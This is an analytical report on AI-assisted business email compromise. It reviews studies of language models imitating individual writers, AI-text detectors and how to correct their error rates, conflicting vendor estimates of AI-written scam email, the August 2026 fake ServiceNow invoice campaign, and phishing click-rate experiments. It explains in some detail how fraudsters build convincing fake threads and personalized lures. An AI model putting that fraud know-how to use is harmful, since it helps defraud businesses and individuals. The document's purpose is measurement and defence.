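| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

Most of the apparent success in the email row can't be imitation, because the software accepted about 85% of emails by models that had never seen the person's writing (last column). It probably accepted them because each covered the same content as the real email it was compared with. Giving the models samples of the person's writing raised the acceptance rate by about 11 percentage points.

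In a second, more informative test, Wang and colleagues used other software to pick the most likely authors from among the 150. When the language models were given no samples of a person's writing, the right person was among the software's top five guesses for 27 to 29% of the generated emails. With five samples, this rose to 56 to 62%, compared with 80% for genuine emails. So the models did pick up something of how these people wrote at work, and rather more than they did for bloggers.

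Giving the models up to ten samples made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new email cut the top-five rate for emails from 69% to 36% in a smaller follow-up. Wang and colleagues suspect that the narrower selection captured too little of the person's range. If so, a criminal who uses only old invoice emails as samples may get a weaker imitation of Dave, though his range hardly matters if the fake email is also about an invoice.

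Zeng and Nini also tested GPT-4o on Enron emails, but found it less successful at imitation. They had the model rewrite one person's emails, text messages or tweets in another person's style, using instructions that ranged from a single sentence to a detailed checklist of habits. They then tested the results with six verification methods, three of them based on neural networks. The imitations generally failed to pass as the work of the person being imitated. Some methods rejected them more reliably than they rejected writing by other real people, partly because the model used a more varied and less predictable vocabulary than people do.

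The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A model that rewrites a person's text may keep some of the original phrasing, whereas one that starts from a summary has less of that phrasing to keep. Zeng and Nini also used a version of the Enron emails with the signatures and routine greetings and closings removed. Removing them makes sense for forensic work because they are too easy to fake, but a bookkeeper sees them, and they may be most of what she would recognise.

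The most recent comparison used newer models and still found most of them poor at imitating individual writers. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, chose the 100 most consistent writers from 2,144 Amazon reviewers. They gave six models three reviews by each person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. They then measured the distance between the imitation and the originals using software trained to place texts by the same author close together. The average distance was 0.20 between reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people. An imitation counted as successful if its distance from the originals was below 0.265.

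Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Detailed guidance on style helped a few models slightly and made Grok worse. The conditions also favoured the imitator, because five of the six models were better at copying people who wrote more consistently.

Gemini got its higher score largely by copying. Under the simpler instructions, Gupta and Ishihara found 743 sentences in its reviews that exactly matched the samples, compared with 58 matches between different reviews by the same human. Explicitly telling Gemini not to copy reduced its count only to 690. The other models reused fewer of a person's stock phrases than the person did.

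A criminal can imitate someone by copying his sentences, even though a linguist would count that as a failure to learn his style. If Dave ends half his emails with "shout if the oak's short again", repeating that sentence word for word in a fake email is an excellent way to sound like him to the bookkeeper.

These studies probably understate what a determined criminal could do. The newest used models from around the end of 2025, and better ones have come out since. All three studies relied on prompting. Wang and colleagues left out fine-tuning partly because ordinary users have too few writing samples, but a criminal with access to someone's mailbox could have thousands of sent emails. More elaborate attacks also do better. Alperin and colleagues (2025), whose work Gupta and Ishihara review, got imitations past verification software up to 78% of the time.

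The studies may overstate how well a language model could imitate someone in a real attack, because the writing samples were always the same kind of text as the imitation, such as emails for imitating emails. A criminal who has only an executive's public posts has to guess how that person writes in private, and Wang and colleagues note that they did not test this.

### Whether the fraud needs a close imitation

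An imitation has to be much closer to pass authorship-verification software than to fool a busy employee. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then wrote to her family and friends as her for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. His messages fooled at least some of the people who knew her, although forensic linguists later saw that his semicolons served a different grammatical function from hers.

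Many BEC victims don't know the supposed writer nearly that well. A home buyer may have received only two emails from the title company, and a clerk at a large firm may never have received one from the chief executive. Such victims have hardly any personal style to check a message against, so a plausible professional tone is enough.

An impersonation email needs little personality, as an example from a recent prosecution shows. In October 2024, an employee of a large New York investment bank received an email, supposedly from the chief executive, that began "We need to loop you into a deal we've been working on", a sentence thousands of executives could have written. It came with a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call, which gave the employee a reason to keep quiet and someone to trust. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the email from a federal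 indictment that accuses three men of taking part in a $129 million fraud. Prosecutors allege that the group used AI to mimic chief executives, and the men are presumed innocent.

Other criminals invent earlier emails to give their requests context. In August 2026 Microsoft (2026) found a campaign in which a fake chief executive appeared to forward an exchange with the president of the software company ServiceNow about an invoice. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the criminals sent more than a million emails and asked for payments of nearly $50,000. Mimecast's *BEC Campaign Using AI Generated Fake Email Threads* also describes invented threads, in which an executive approves an urgent payment.

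Both companies saw signs of AI in these campaigns, but the AI seems to have supplied a believable story rather than an imitation of each executive's style. At that volume, probably nobody gathered samples of each executive's writing. The emails also had flaws. Microsoft points to the misspelling "ACH Parment" and to a forwarded thread that lacked the usual header details.

A thief who hijacks a mailbox can write into a real conversation. Fortune (2022) reported that, before ChatGPT was released, a San Francisco nonprofit lost $650,000 after thieves broke into its bookkeeper's email account and joined an existing thread. The people on that thread already knew what the payment was for and expected to make it, so the thieves only had to change where it went. That can take only two lines, which leaves little room to sound unlike the person being impersonated.

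Style probably matters most when the victim knows the supposed writer well and the criminal has to keep a conversation going. If a bookkeeper asks a criminal posing as Dave why he changed banks and whether his daughter's wedding went well, a stiff reply in flawless business English might make her call him to check. A model with access to Dave's old emails would have a better chance of writing a passable reply, which only has to avoid seeming odd to her.

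## How often scam emails are written by AI, and how anyone can tell

The FBI's AI label depends on what victims happen to notice. Security companies can examine the emails themselves. They either run detection software over large numbers of emails to estimate what share AI wrote, or search a single campaign for traces of AI, often in the hidden code that controls an email's layout.

### What a detector scores

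An AI-text detector scores each text and flags it as machine-written if the score passes a cut-off. It needs no samples of the supposed sender's writing, unlike style measures that test whether that person wrote an email.

One common approach relies on models' tendency to produce likely words. The detector uses a language model to calculate how probable each word in the email was, given the words before it. After "I hope this message finds", almost any model will give "you well" a high probability. People more often choose words the model rates as unlikely, as Dave does when he calls an invoice "the damage".

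Some subjects are more predictable than others, whoever is writing. Bao and colleagues deal with this in a detector called Fast-DetectGPT by comparing the text with alternatives, in which the model picks other words at each point:

score = (log-probability of the actual text − average log-probability of the alternatives) ÷ standard deviation of the alternatives

A log-probability closer to zero means a more predictable text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suspicious email has a log-probability of −110, while the alternatives average −140 with a standard deviation of 12. The email is 2.5 standard deviations above that average, so its score is 2.5, which suggests that a model wrote it. If one of Dave's real emails has a log-probability of −150 and its alternatives average −145 with the same standard deviation, its score is about −0.4.

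The other main approach is to train software on labelled examples. For *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024), Mimecast's data scientists used more than 70,000 emails from the company's records and 17,000 they generated with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The software learned which language features separated the two groups.

Both approaches make mistakes. A careful human writer can be very predictable, and a criminal can ask a model to write sloppily. Short emails are hard for detectors because they contain too little text, just as 60 words were too few to identify Dave.

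### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The detector will flag some emails that people wrote and miss some that a model wrote. Researchers can correct for these errors if they know the false-alarm rate (the share of human-written emails that the detector flags) and the detection rate (the share of AI-written emails that it flags).

Researchers can measure a detector's false alarms by running it on scam emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when hardly anyone used a language model to write them. If the detector flags 200 out of 10,000 scam emails from early 2022, nearly all of the 200 must be mistakes, so the false-alarm rate is about 2%. To measure the detection rate, researchers have models write emails and count how many the detector catches.

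The true share of AI-written emails is then

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written emails, wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones, and flags 16% of this month's emails overall. The true share of AI-written emails is (0.16 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 16%. Out of 1,000 emails, AI wrote about 159. The detector misses about 16 of those and wrongly flags about 17 of the other 841, so the two kinds of mistake happen to nearly cancel out and the correction barely changes the estimate.

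False alarms and missed AI-written emails usually don't cancel out this way. If the false-alarm rate were 10%, the same 16% flagged would mean that AI wrote only 7.5% of the emails. If the rate were 16%, it would mean that AI wrote none of them. If the false-alarm rate were 2% but the detector caught only half of AI-written emails, the true share would be 29%.

The arithmetic is the same as for the FBI's label, except that researchers can measure the error rates instead of guessing them. A false-alarm rate measured on emails from 2022 may be out of date, because scammers who write their own emails may since have picked up phrases from AI-written ones. Researchers measure the detection rate on emails they had models write, but a criminal might use a newer model or edit the result. If that makes real AI-written emails harder to catch, the corrected estimate will be too low.

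A good estimate of the AI-written share of a month's email also doesn't show whether AI wrote a particular message. In the example, about 89% of flagged emails were AI-written. But if AI had written only 1% of the emails, the same detector would flag about 9 AI-written and 20 human-written emails in every 1,000, so most of its flags would be wrong.

### The Columbia and Barracuda study

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) gives the best public estimate. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda, studied hundreds of thousands of spam and BEC emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They ran three AI-text detectors, calibrating each on emails from before ChatGPT and on AI-written emails they had generated.

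All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI-written emails after ChatGPT's release. The most precise one classified about 51% of spam and 14% of BEC emails from April 2025 as AI-written. Hao and colleagues treat both figures as minimums, presumably because a detector that rarely flags human writing will miss some AI writing.

The AI-written share is much lower for BEC than for spam. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes BEC as a precise attack, typically aimed at a senior person such as the finance chief. A criminal who sends a few carefully chosen emails saves less time by automating them than a spammer does. Some of the gap could also come from the detectors, if BEC emails are shorter and so harder to flag as AI-written.

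The AI-written emails were more formal than the others and had fewer grammatical errors, but they expressed no more urgency. In Hao's summary, attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails and have not changed their strategies (quoted in Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

The researchers also found groups of spam emails that looked like rewordings of one message. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers send several versions of an advert to see which does best. The criminals may have been testing their emails, but they could have produced the same variants just to get past filters that block repeated messages. Showing that they were testing would require evidence that they tracked the responses and dropped the weaker versions.

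These rewordings also affect the headline figures, which count emails rather than criminals or campaigns. One spammer who has a model reword a message a thousand times adds a thousand AI-written emails to the total, so the 51% doesn't mean that half of spammers use AI.

The study covers only emails that Barracuda caught. If polished writing helps a scam past the filter, the most successful AI-written emails are missing from the data, and the true shares are higher. The study also measures attempts, and the AI-written share of frauds that worked could be quite different. If 14% of the BEC complaints the FBI received in 2025 did involve AI-written emails, only about 1 in 25 victims of those emails would have mentioned AI.

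The estimate is now about 20 months old. Chatbots have become much better and more popular since April 2025, so AI probably writes more than 14% of BEC emails now, but this study can't show how much more. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors behind the study, told Craig that reliable, up-to-date statistics on cybercrime trends aren't publicly available because big technology companies and their customers own most of the data (*The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here's How to Get Ready*, 2026).

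### Where the 40% figure came from

Many articles give a much higher figure, that AI wrote 40% of BEC emails by mid-2024. The figure comes from VIPRE Security Group, which sells email security. It appeared in the headline of the company's July 31, 2024 press release, *The New Face of Fraud*, which announced a report on the second quarter of that year.

The trade press quickly repeated the 40% figure. Infosecurity Magazine's *BEC Attacks Surge 20% Annually Thanks to AI Tooling* also credited AI with the rise in BEC that VIPRE had recorded over the year. Even if the 40% figure is correct, it doesn't show that AI caused the rise, because criminals might have sent the same number of emails without AI.

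SC Media's *AI-generated emails make up 40% of BEC lures, security firm says* (2024) reports that VIPRE got the 40% figure by running a sample of BEC emails sent to its customers through several AI-text detectors, including GPTZero, Quillbot, ZeroGPT, Sapling and Scribbr. SC Media asked how many emails were in the sample but got no answer.

The sample size probably matters less than how often the tools flag human-written scam emails and what VIPRE did when the tools disagreed. A few hundred emails would be enough to tell 40% from 14%, provided VIPRE chose them at random. Suppose each of the five tools wrongly flags 5% of human-written emails, the mistakes are independent, and an email counts as AI-written if any one tool flags it. The combined false-alarm rate is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Even if the tools together caught every AI-written email, a flagged share of 40% would mean a true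 share of only about 22%. If VIPRE instead required all five tools to agree, there would be almost no false alarms and the 40% could be too low. Correcting the figure would require knowing which rule VIPRE used and the tools' error rates.

It is also unclear how much of an email AI had to write for VIPRE to count it as AI-written. According to Information Security Buzz's *How AI is Shaping Fraud* (2024), AI had probably created the entire message "in some instances", which suggests that a person wrote part of it in others.

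VIPRE also seems to define BEC very broadly. It classed 49% of the 226 million spam emails it detected that quarter as BEC, or about 111 million emails. These can hardly all be the precise attacks on senior employees that Barracuda describes. If Barracuda would call many of them spam, the two companies' figures may conflict less than they appear to, but the 40% is then a poor guide to the kind of fraud that the shop-fitting firm faces. The Columbia figure of 14% is far more credible for that kind of fraud, and it is for a date almost a year later.

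### Estimates from under 5% to over 80%

Other companies' figures differ even more. Mimecast ran its detector on 2,000 emails a month from January 2022 to March 2025 and found that AI wrote up to 10% of the emails in a single month. The sample included both ordinary and malicious emails, so the figure doesn't directly measure how many scams AI writes. Honest people also write with AI, so a bookkeeper who treated every AI-written email as fraud would soon be ignoring emails from real suppliers.

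Mimecast also lists phrases that suggest AI, such as "delve deeper into this" and "I hope this message finds you well". For one BEC email, the only indicator it gives is the greeting "Hello!". People were writing "Hello!" long before ChatGPT, so the greeting is very weak evidence unless the supposed sender never uses it.

*Phishing Trends Report (Updated for 2026)*, from Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to spot phishing, covers samples of phishing emails that got past companies' filters and that employees then reported (Baker and Cartier, 2026). The share that showed signs of AI was 4% in November 2025, 56% in December and 40% in January 2026.

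Hoxhunt's analysts judged whether emails were AI-generated by looking for features such as polished grammar, emojis next to the requested action, rounded buttons, boxes with a thick left border, and comments in the code such as "Main Content". They didn't score the wording with a detector. A human designer can produce any of these features. In their methodology, Baker and Cartier describe the emails as "possibly executed via generative AI", a weaker claim than the "AI-generated" in their summary.

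Still, false alarms alone can't easily explain the jump in December. If only 4% of November's phishing emails had these features, human-written ones can't have had them much more often that month. The November sample was smaller than the others, but Baker and Cartier say earlier months gave similar results.

The rise from 4% to 56% in one month is easier to explain if a few large operations, or the makers of one popular phishing kit, switched to a new template and sent it to a great many people. Thousands of separate gangs would probably take longer to adopt a new tool, so the rise may not reflect a change in how most criminals work. Baker and Cartier describe mass campaigns built on generic templates. They also found emails in which the software had left a placeholder such as "##victimdomain##" where the target's details should have been.

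Only 8.3% of the emails with signs of AI used invoices as a lure, and many of the rest promised things like free phones or airline rewards. The method would also miss much of BEC, because a short, plain-text email has no buttons, boxes or code comments.

KnowBe4, another company that sells training and email security, gives the highest estimate. It found in 2025 that 82.6% of phishing emails "exhibited some use of AI", according to Security Magazine's *82% of all phishing emails utilized AI*. Hoxhunt found under 5% a month for most of the same year. Much of the difference probably depends on what KnowBe4 counts as "some use". KnowBe4 also reported that 76.4% of phishing campaigns varied their emails from one recipient to the next, and described the variations as AI-generated. If it counts such variation as a use of AI, its figure would include emails written by people. Ordinary software could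 also swap names and subject lines long before language models existed.

| Source | Emails examined | Date | Basis for identifying AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Spam that Barracuda detected | April 2025 | Calibrated detector | At least 51% |
| Hao and colleagues | BEC that Barracuda detected | April 2025 | Calibrated detector | At least 14% |
| VIPRE Security Group | BEC, broadly defined | April–June 2024 | Several detection tools | 40% |
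| Mimecast | Ordinary and malicious email | Highest month up to March 2025 | Detector trained on emails | Up to 10% |
| Baker and Cartier | Phishing that employees reported | November 2025 to January 2026 | Layout, tone and code comments | 4%, then 56%, then 40% |
| Security Magazine, on KnowBe4 | Phishing | 2025 | "Some use of AI" | 82.6% |

Some writers infer AI use from timing rather than from the emails themselves. SC Media cites the security company SlashNext, which reported a 1,265% increase in phishing between the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and the first quarter of 2023. A rise in volume doesn't show who or what wrote the emails. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam text messages that people had posted on Reddit, also found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023, in scams that ask for a reply. But the researchers point out that ready-made phishing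 kits were spreading at the same time, and say that they can't distinguish human from AI text or measure AI's influence.

### The ServiceNow campaign of August 2026

Investigators with access to a whole campaign can look for more direct evidence. The fake ServiceNow invoices Microsoft found in August 2026 are a good example because Microsoft published many details about them.

On July 31, someone registered a lookalike domain, service-nowinc[.]com, and a second domain to receive replies. Between August 3 and 5, the criminals used accounts at several outside email services to send more than a million emails, 87.7% of them to users in the United States. They wrote to accounts payable departments, posing as their company's chief executive or another senior manager, and asked for an ACH payment of nearly $50,000.

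Each email had three parts. In a short note at the top, the executive appeared to approve the "invoice below" and tell the recipient to ask if they needed a PDF. The invoice, placed under the executive's signature, was for an annual ServiceNow subscription and included logos, an invoice number, due dates, itemized charges and the name of the recipient's company. The bank details were for accounts that the criminals controlled, at different banks in different samples. In two "forwarded" emails at the bottom, the executive and ServiceNow's president appeared to discuss the purchase and how to handle the invoice. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had broken into ServiceNow or the other companies named in the emails.

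A clerk who doubted the request could scroll down and find what looked like its background. The criminals could do all this without access to a mailbox. They needed only a list of companies, their executives and the finance staff's email addresses, which software could insert into a template.

Microsoft saw several signs that a language model had helped to build that template:

- long comments in the HTML, the code that sets an email's layout, explaining what each part was for
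- labelled sections with wordy headings in capitals, and comments on even minor style settings
- very uniform construction, with invoice identifiers and the story staying largely the same while the company details changed
- em dashes, and banners made of rows of equals signs

Chatbots often comment their code this way. A criminal has little reason to type such comments by hand, and recipients never see them. The em dashes are much weaker evidence, since Dave's genuine emails are full of dashes. Any mail-merge program also produces uniform emails. Microsoft doesn't give a false-alarm rate for these signs, such as how often they turn up in templates people made before ChatGPT.

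The emails also contained mistakes. Besides the misspelled "ACH Parment" and the missing header details in the forwarded thread, the display name didn't match the sender's address. The older messages were aligned with the newest one, although a real thread would usually indent or group them. In the forwarded thread, the executive asked for the invoice to go straight to the accounts department, with "no need to copy me", yet the email that delivered the invoice supposedly came from the executive.

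"Parment" looks more like a person's typing error than a model's, so a person may have written the subject lines and had a model build the rest. Microsoft says the signs suggest generative AI but "do not independently establish the extent to which AI generated campaign content". A model might have written everything, including the fake conversation, or only tidied up the layout of a fraud that a person had written. In the introduction to the same post, Microsoft says less cautiously that AI has enabled criminals to improve their templates and tailor their emails. Smalley reported both this claim and the caveat.

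The campaign also shows how easily one use of AI can distort a monthly percentage. A criminal could have produced this template in a single session with a chatbot. A company that counted each email, rather than counting the whole campaign as one attack, would record more than a million AI-assisted attacks.

Traces of AI can occasionally be much stronger. KnowBe4's *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* describes a phishing page whose code included a comment in Chinese giving the script's purpose as keeping out automated security checks to a "Zero False Positive Level". KnowBe4 concludes that the phrase came straight from the criminal's instructions to the model. Another comment identified the Telegram address to which the page sent stolen data, which a criminal seems unlikely to have written for his own use.

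The absence of traces proves little, because a criminal can delete the comments or ask the model to leave them out. AI use can also be hard to detect in malicious software. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a program so well made that analysts first thought a coordinated team had written it. One developer had built it with an AI coding tool, which the analysts learned from the developer's own security lapse, not from studying the program. An email like the one to the shop-fitting firm gives investigators even less to study, because a criminal can ask a chatbot for three sentences about a change of bank and paste them into a plain email, which has no template code.

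## Whether AI-written emails deceive more people

Counting AI-written emails doesn't show whether they cause extra losses, because a criminal without AI might have written an equally good email. To test whether AI-written emails deceive more people, researchers send harmless imitation phishing emails and measure the share of recipients who click the link (the click-through rate). The result depends heavily on the comparison, since AI-written emails may get far more clicks than mass-mailed spam but no more than emails written by a practiced fraudster.

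### The first experiments

*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the earliest experiments, with 112 participants. Between 19 and 28% clicked on generic phishing emails, and 30 to 44% clicked on emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4. The click rate was 69 to 79% for emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for designing phishing emails by hand.

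Later that year, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) that AI-written phishing emails had become as effective as human-written ones. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly split them into four groups.

| Group | Email | Clicked |
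|---|---|---|
| Control | An old spam email, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Human expert | One invitation to join a research project, the same for everyone | 54% |
| AI | A different email for each person, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using an AI-compiled profile | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, with a person free to make corrections | 56% |

The AI emails got about 4.5 times as many clicks as the control email and no more than the human expert's. The groups were small: 3 of 26 people clicked in the control group and 14 of 26 in the AI group. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but the tie with the expert is much less certain. With about 25 people in each group, the AI's true click rate could be more than 25 percentage points above or below the expert's.

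AI alone also can't explain the 4.5-fold gain, since the human expert achieved it too. The control was a spam email that the researchers had to tone down because email programs kept blocking it. The other emails used established persuasion techniques and offered students and researchers something they might well want.

Heiding and colleagues describe the result as a significant improvement on the previous year's AI. But AI caught up partly because the emails written by human experts did worse, falling from 69–79% to 54%. Human experts presumably didn't become less skilled in a year. The two experiments used different people and different emails, so comparing them is a poor way to measure AI's progress.

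A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, came out in June 2026 with the same 101 participants and percentages, so it is not a new result about current models.

### Where Microsoft's "4.5x" came from

The *Digital Defense Report 2025* (Microsoft, 2025) reports that 54% of recipients clicked when AI automated the phishing, against 12% for ordinary phishing emails, a 4.5-fold increase. These figures come from the 101-person experiment, which Microsoft cites in an endnote. The claim therefore rests on 17 clicks by university students and staff, not on the roughly 5 billion emails Microsoft screens each day.

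Microsoft left out the human expert's 54%. It also repeated the 54% and 12% in an infographic, *AI’s double-edged influence* (2025), without naming the experiment. A note in the infographic attributes all data to Microsoft's own incident response team unless otherwise stated, so a reader would naturally assume the figures came from real attacks.

PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* wrongly makes the comparison with "human ones" in its headline. The experiment found no difference between AI and a skilled human. On a web page about the same report, Microsoft puts AI's advantage over traditional campaigns at three times rather than 4.5.

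### Older volunteers

For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (September 2025), reporters had chatbots write several dozen phishing emails aimed at older people. They picked the nine that seemed most likely to work, and Heiding helped test them on 108 volunteers. About 11% clicked, according to the full story in Carrier Management (2025).

This shows that chatbots can write emails that some older people click on, but not whether a human would have done better or worse, because no group received human-written emails. The story mentions that 5.8% of the test emails that clients of the security company Proofpoint sent to their employees succeeded. Those were different emails to different people, so the gap between 5.8% and 11% is little evidence about the effect of AI. The 11% is also slightly below the 12% that old spam got in Heiding's university experiment, but that doesn't show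 that chatbots write worse than spammers.

### Tests inside large organizations

The test closest to BEC is *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), in which Bethany and colleagues sent emails to about 9,000 university employees. In lateral phishing, the criminal writes from a colleague's hijacked account. The AI-written emails worked about as well as human-written ones, and in some cases better. The two performed about the same when the sender was supposedly the recipient's supervisor, which was one of the most effective scenarios. That makes sense if employees respond mainly to who is writing.

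Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest and newest test of personalized emails, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, with a German university that was giving its 7,741 staff security training. For 3,310 staff who had information about them online, software searched for each person's email address, and language models then compiled a profile and wrote an email. A senior security researcher did the same by hand for 100 others, taking five minutes to read and two minutes to write for each. The remaining staff got a generic email, either a password reset written by a human or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

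The personalized AI emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with 3.7% for the generic AI email and 4.1% for the generic human one. The researcher's manually written emails got clicks from 24.2%.

AI made no difference to the generic emails, and a human was far better than AI at personalized ones. Czybik and colleagues put the advantage of AI personalization over generic email at 2.74 times, which is probably too high. Only people with an online presence could receive a personalized email, while most of the generic emails went to people without one, who seem to click less. Some people with an online presence also received generic emails, and 3.3 to 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the email and how much information was available. The average across those groups was about 7% for the generic AI email and 5% for the human one, so personalization raised clicks by a factor of roughly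 1.5 to 2. This is a rough estimate because each group had only about 100 people.

People were least likely to click when the models had the longest profiles of them, apparently because the models paraphrased the details loosely.

Czybik and colleagues reasonably consider their 10.0% a minimum, since they used small models that ran on their own hardware and had warned staff to expect phishing. The best commercial models are now much stronger, so the human-written emails' lead may have shrunk or disappeared. The 24.2% is not a maximum either, since it comes from one researcher who had seven minutes per email.

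| Experiment | People | AI compared with generic email | AI compared with a skilled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, GPT-4 | 112 | About 1.6 times the clicks | About half the clicks |
| Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 101 | About 4.5 times | About the same |
| Czybik and colleagues, small local models | 7,741 | 2.74 times, or about 1.5 to 2 for similar people | About 0.4 times |

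Click rates vary widely even without AI, so any comparison with AI-written emails depends heavily on which generic email is used. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, includes a 2017 test on 7,225 undergraduates. An email threatening their course registration had a click rate of 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% across all the emails. Choosing the right topic therefore made about as much difference as AI personalization did in the German experiment.

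Other recent studies measure people's opinions of an email rather than their behavior. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails. But the real emails came from a collection of phishing that people had recognized and reported, so the most convincing human-written ones may be missing. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) measures whether people say they would click, which may differ from what they actually do.

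### From a click to a payment

None of these experiments measures payment fraud. The older volunteers gave no money or bank details, and German staff who clicked saw a page about phishing.

The email to the shop-fitting firm doesn't need a link. That fraud works only if the bookkeeper changes the supplier's bank details, the owner approves the payment, and nobody phones the supplier first. An email that gets more clicks may not get more people through those steps. Suppose 1,000 human-written emails lead to 40 clicks and 2 payments, while 1,000 AI-written ones lead to 100 clicks and 2 payments. AI would then have multiplied clicks by 2.5 without increasing thefts. AI could also increase thefts without getting more initial responses, if it is much better at answering the bookkeeper's questions.

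Clicks matter more directly when the criminal is trying to steal a password. According to Microsoft, BEC attacks typically begin with a compromised account, which criminals get into through phishing or by trying common passwords. If AI gets more people to click, criminals may gain more mailboxes to write from, but only if the victims also enter their passwords.

A company could test payment fraud fairly safely by sending its own finance staff fake invoices, some written by AI and some by a skilled human, and arranging to stop any payment before it left. It would need to send a lot of invoices, because few would succeed.

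### Cheaper emails

AI could raise BEC losses by making each email more likely to succeed. It could also let criminals send many more tailored emails for the same amount of work, even if AI writes no better than people do.

Heiding and colleagues make the case that cost matters more. Researching a target and writing a personalized email by hand took them about 34 minutes, while their software did both for about four cents. They estimate the criminal's expected revenue per email as

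revenue = *m* × *p* × *q*

where *m* is the money from a successful theft, *p* the chance of a click and *q* the chance that a click leads to money. With *m* = $136, *q* = 2.35% and the click rates from their experiment, an email brings in about $1.72 if AI writes it and $1.73 if the human expert does. But they count one minute of human work for the AI email and 30 minutes for the expert's. At average US wages, the criminal using AI comes out $66 an hour ahead, while the one writing by hand loses $31 an hour. The whole difference comes from the time saved.

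The study's best-known claim, which Microsoft repeated, is that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. In the study's table, the human expert makes a profit only in the case where 7.9% of clicks lead to money and the criminal's time is valued at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage. In that case, the expert earns about $6 an hour and the AI earns about $339, about 55 times as much.

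These numbers are shaky. Heiding and colleagues had no good data on how often a click leads to a theft, so they borrowed *q* from marketing, where it measures how often legitimate businesses turn clicks into sales. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge probably makes all their profit estimates too high.

The figure of 30 minutes per email is a bigger problem, because the human expert in the experiment wrote one email for the whole group of about 25 people. That works out to a little over one minute per person, and at that rate the expert would make about $50 an hour instead of losing $31. Heiding and colleagues note that one text wouldn't suit a larger and more varied audience. AI does have a cost advantage there, but their experiment doesn't measure it.

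The German experiment gives a cleaner comparison because the researcher personalized every email. The researcher needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails, which got 24 clicks. The AI emails were less effective but cost only about $0.03 each, so a criminal could get 24 clicks by sending about 240 of them for roughly $7. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by BIFOLD, one of the institutes involved, says human-crafted attacks "cannot be produced at this scale or price".

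### Replies and mule accounts

The cost argument works best for frauds that bring in about $136. The invoice at the shop-fitting firm is worth $48,000, and writing the email by hand takes 34 minutes, which costs about $20 at US wages. That pays off if the email succeeds more than once in 2,400 attempts. Gangs could therefore already afford to hire people to write more of these emails. If few did, something other than the cost of writing was probably holding them back.

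Scammers are limited partly by how many replies they can handle. Victims who reply with questions need quick, convincing answers, and someone who sends 10,000 emails and gets 200 replies in a morning can't answer them all alone. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT for translation, role-playing and answering victims' questions. Current models can keep many such conversations going at once, so this limit is probably weakening.

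Mule accounts are harder to multiply than emails, because each new mule has to open an account in a real person's name or hand over an existing one. If a gang has ten accounts, and each can receive two stolen payments before a bank closes it, the gang can take 20 payments. If AI increases the number of victims willing to pay from 30 to 300, the gang still takes 20, though it can now choose the largest. Microsoft reports that one Nigerian BEC group's methods include managing US-based mules, and describes the places where BEC is concentrated as hubs for recruiting mules and laundering money.

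It is unclear how much the supply of mule accounts limits these thefts. If gangs regularly have accounts to spare, emails that are easier to produce would lead to more thefts. Otherwise, AI would mostly change which victims they rob.

### Estimating the loss that AI adds

A simple formula shows how much the first route, more success per email, could add to losses. Let *L* be the total loss, *a* the share of it that comes from AI-written emails, and *r* the factor by which AI raises an email's chance of getting a payment. AI-written emails then take *a* × *L*. If people had written them instead, they would have succeeded 1/*r* as often and taken *a* × *L* ÷ *r*. The difference is the loss that AI adds:

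added loss = *L* × *a* × (1 − 1/*r*)

The table applies this to the $3.05 billion in BEC losses that the FBI recorded for 2025. The values of *a* and *r* are illustrations, not estimates.

| AI-written share of losses (*a*) | Success factor (*r*) | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | About $406 million |
| 14% | 1.5 | About $142 million |
| 14% | 4.5 | About $332 million |
| Any | 1 | $0 |

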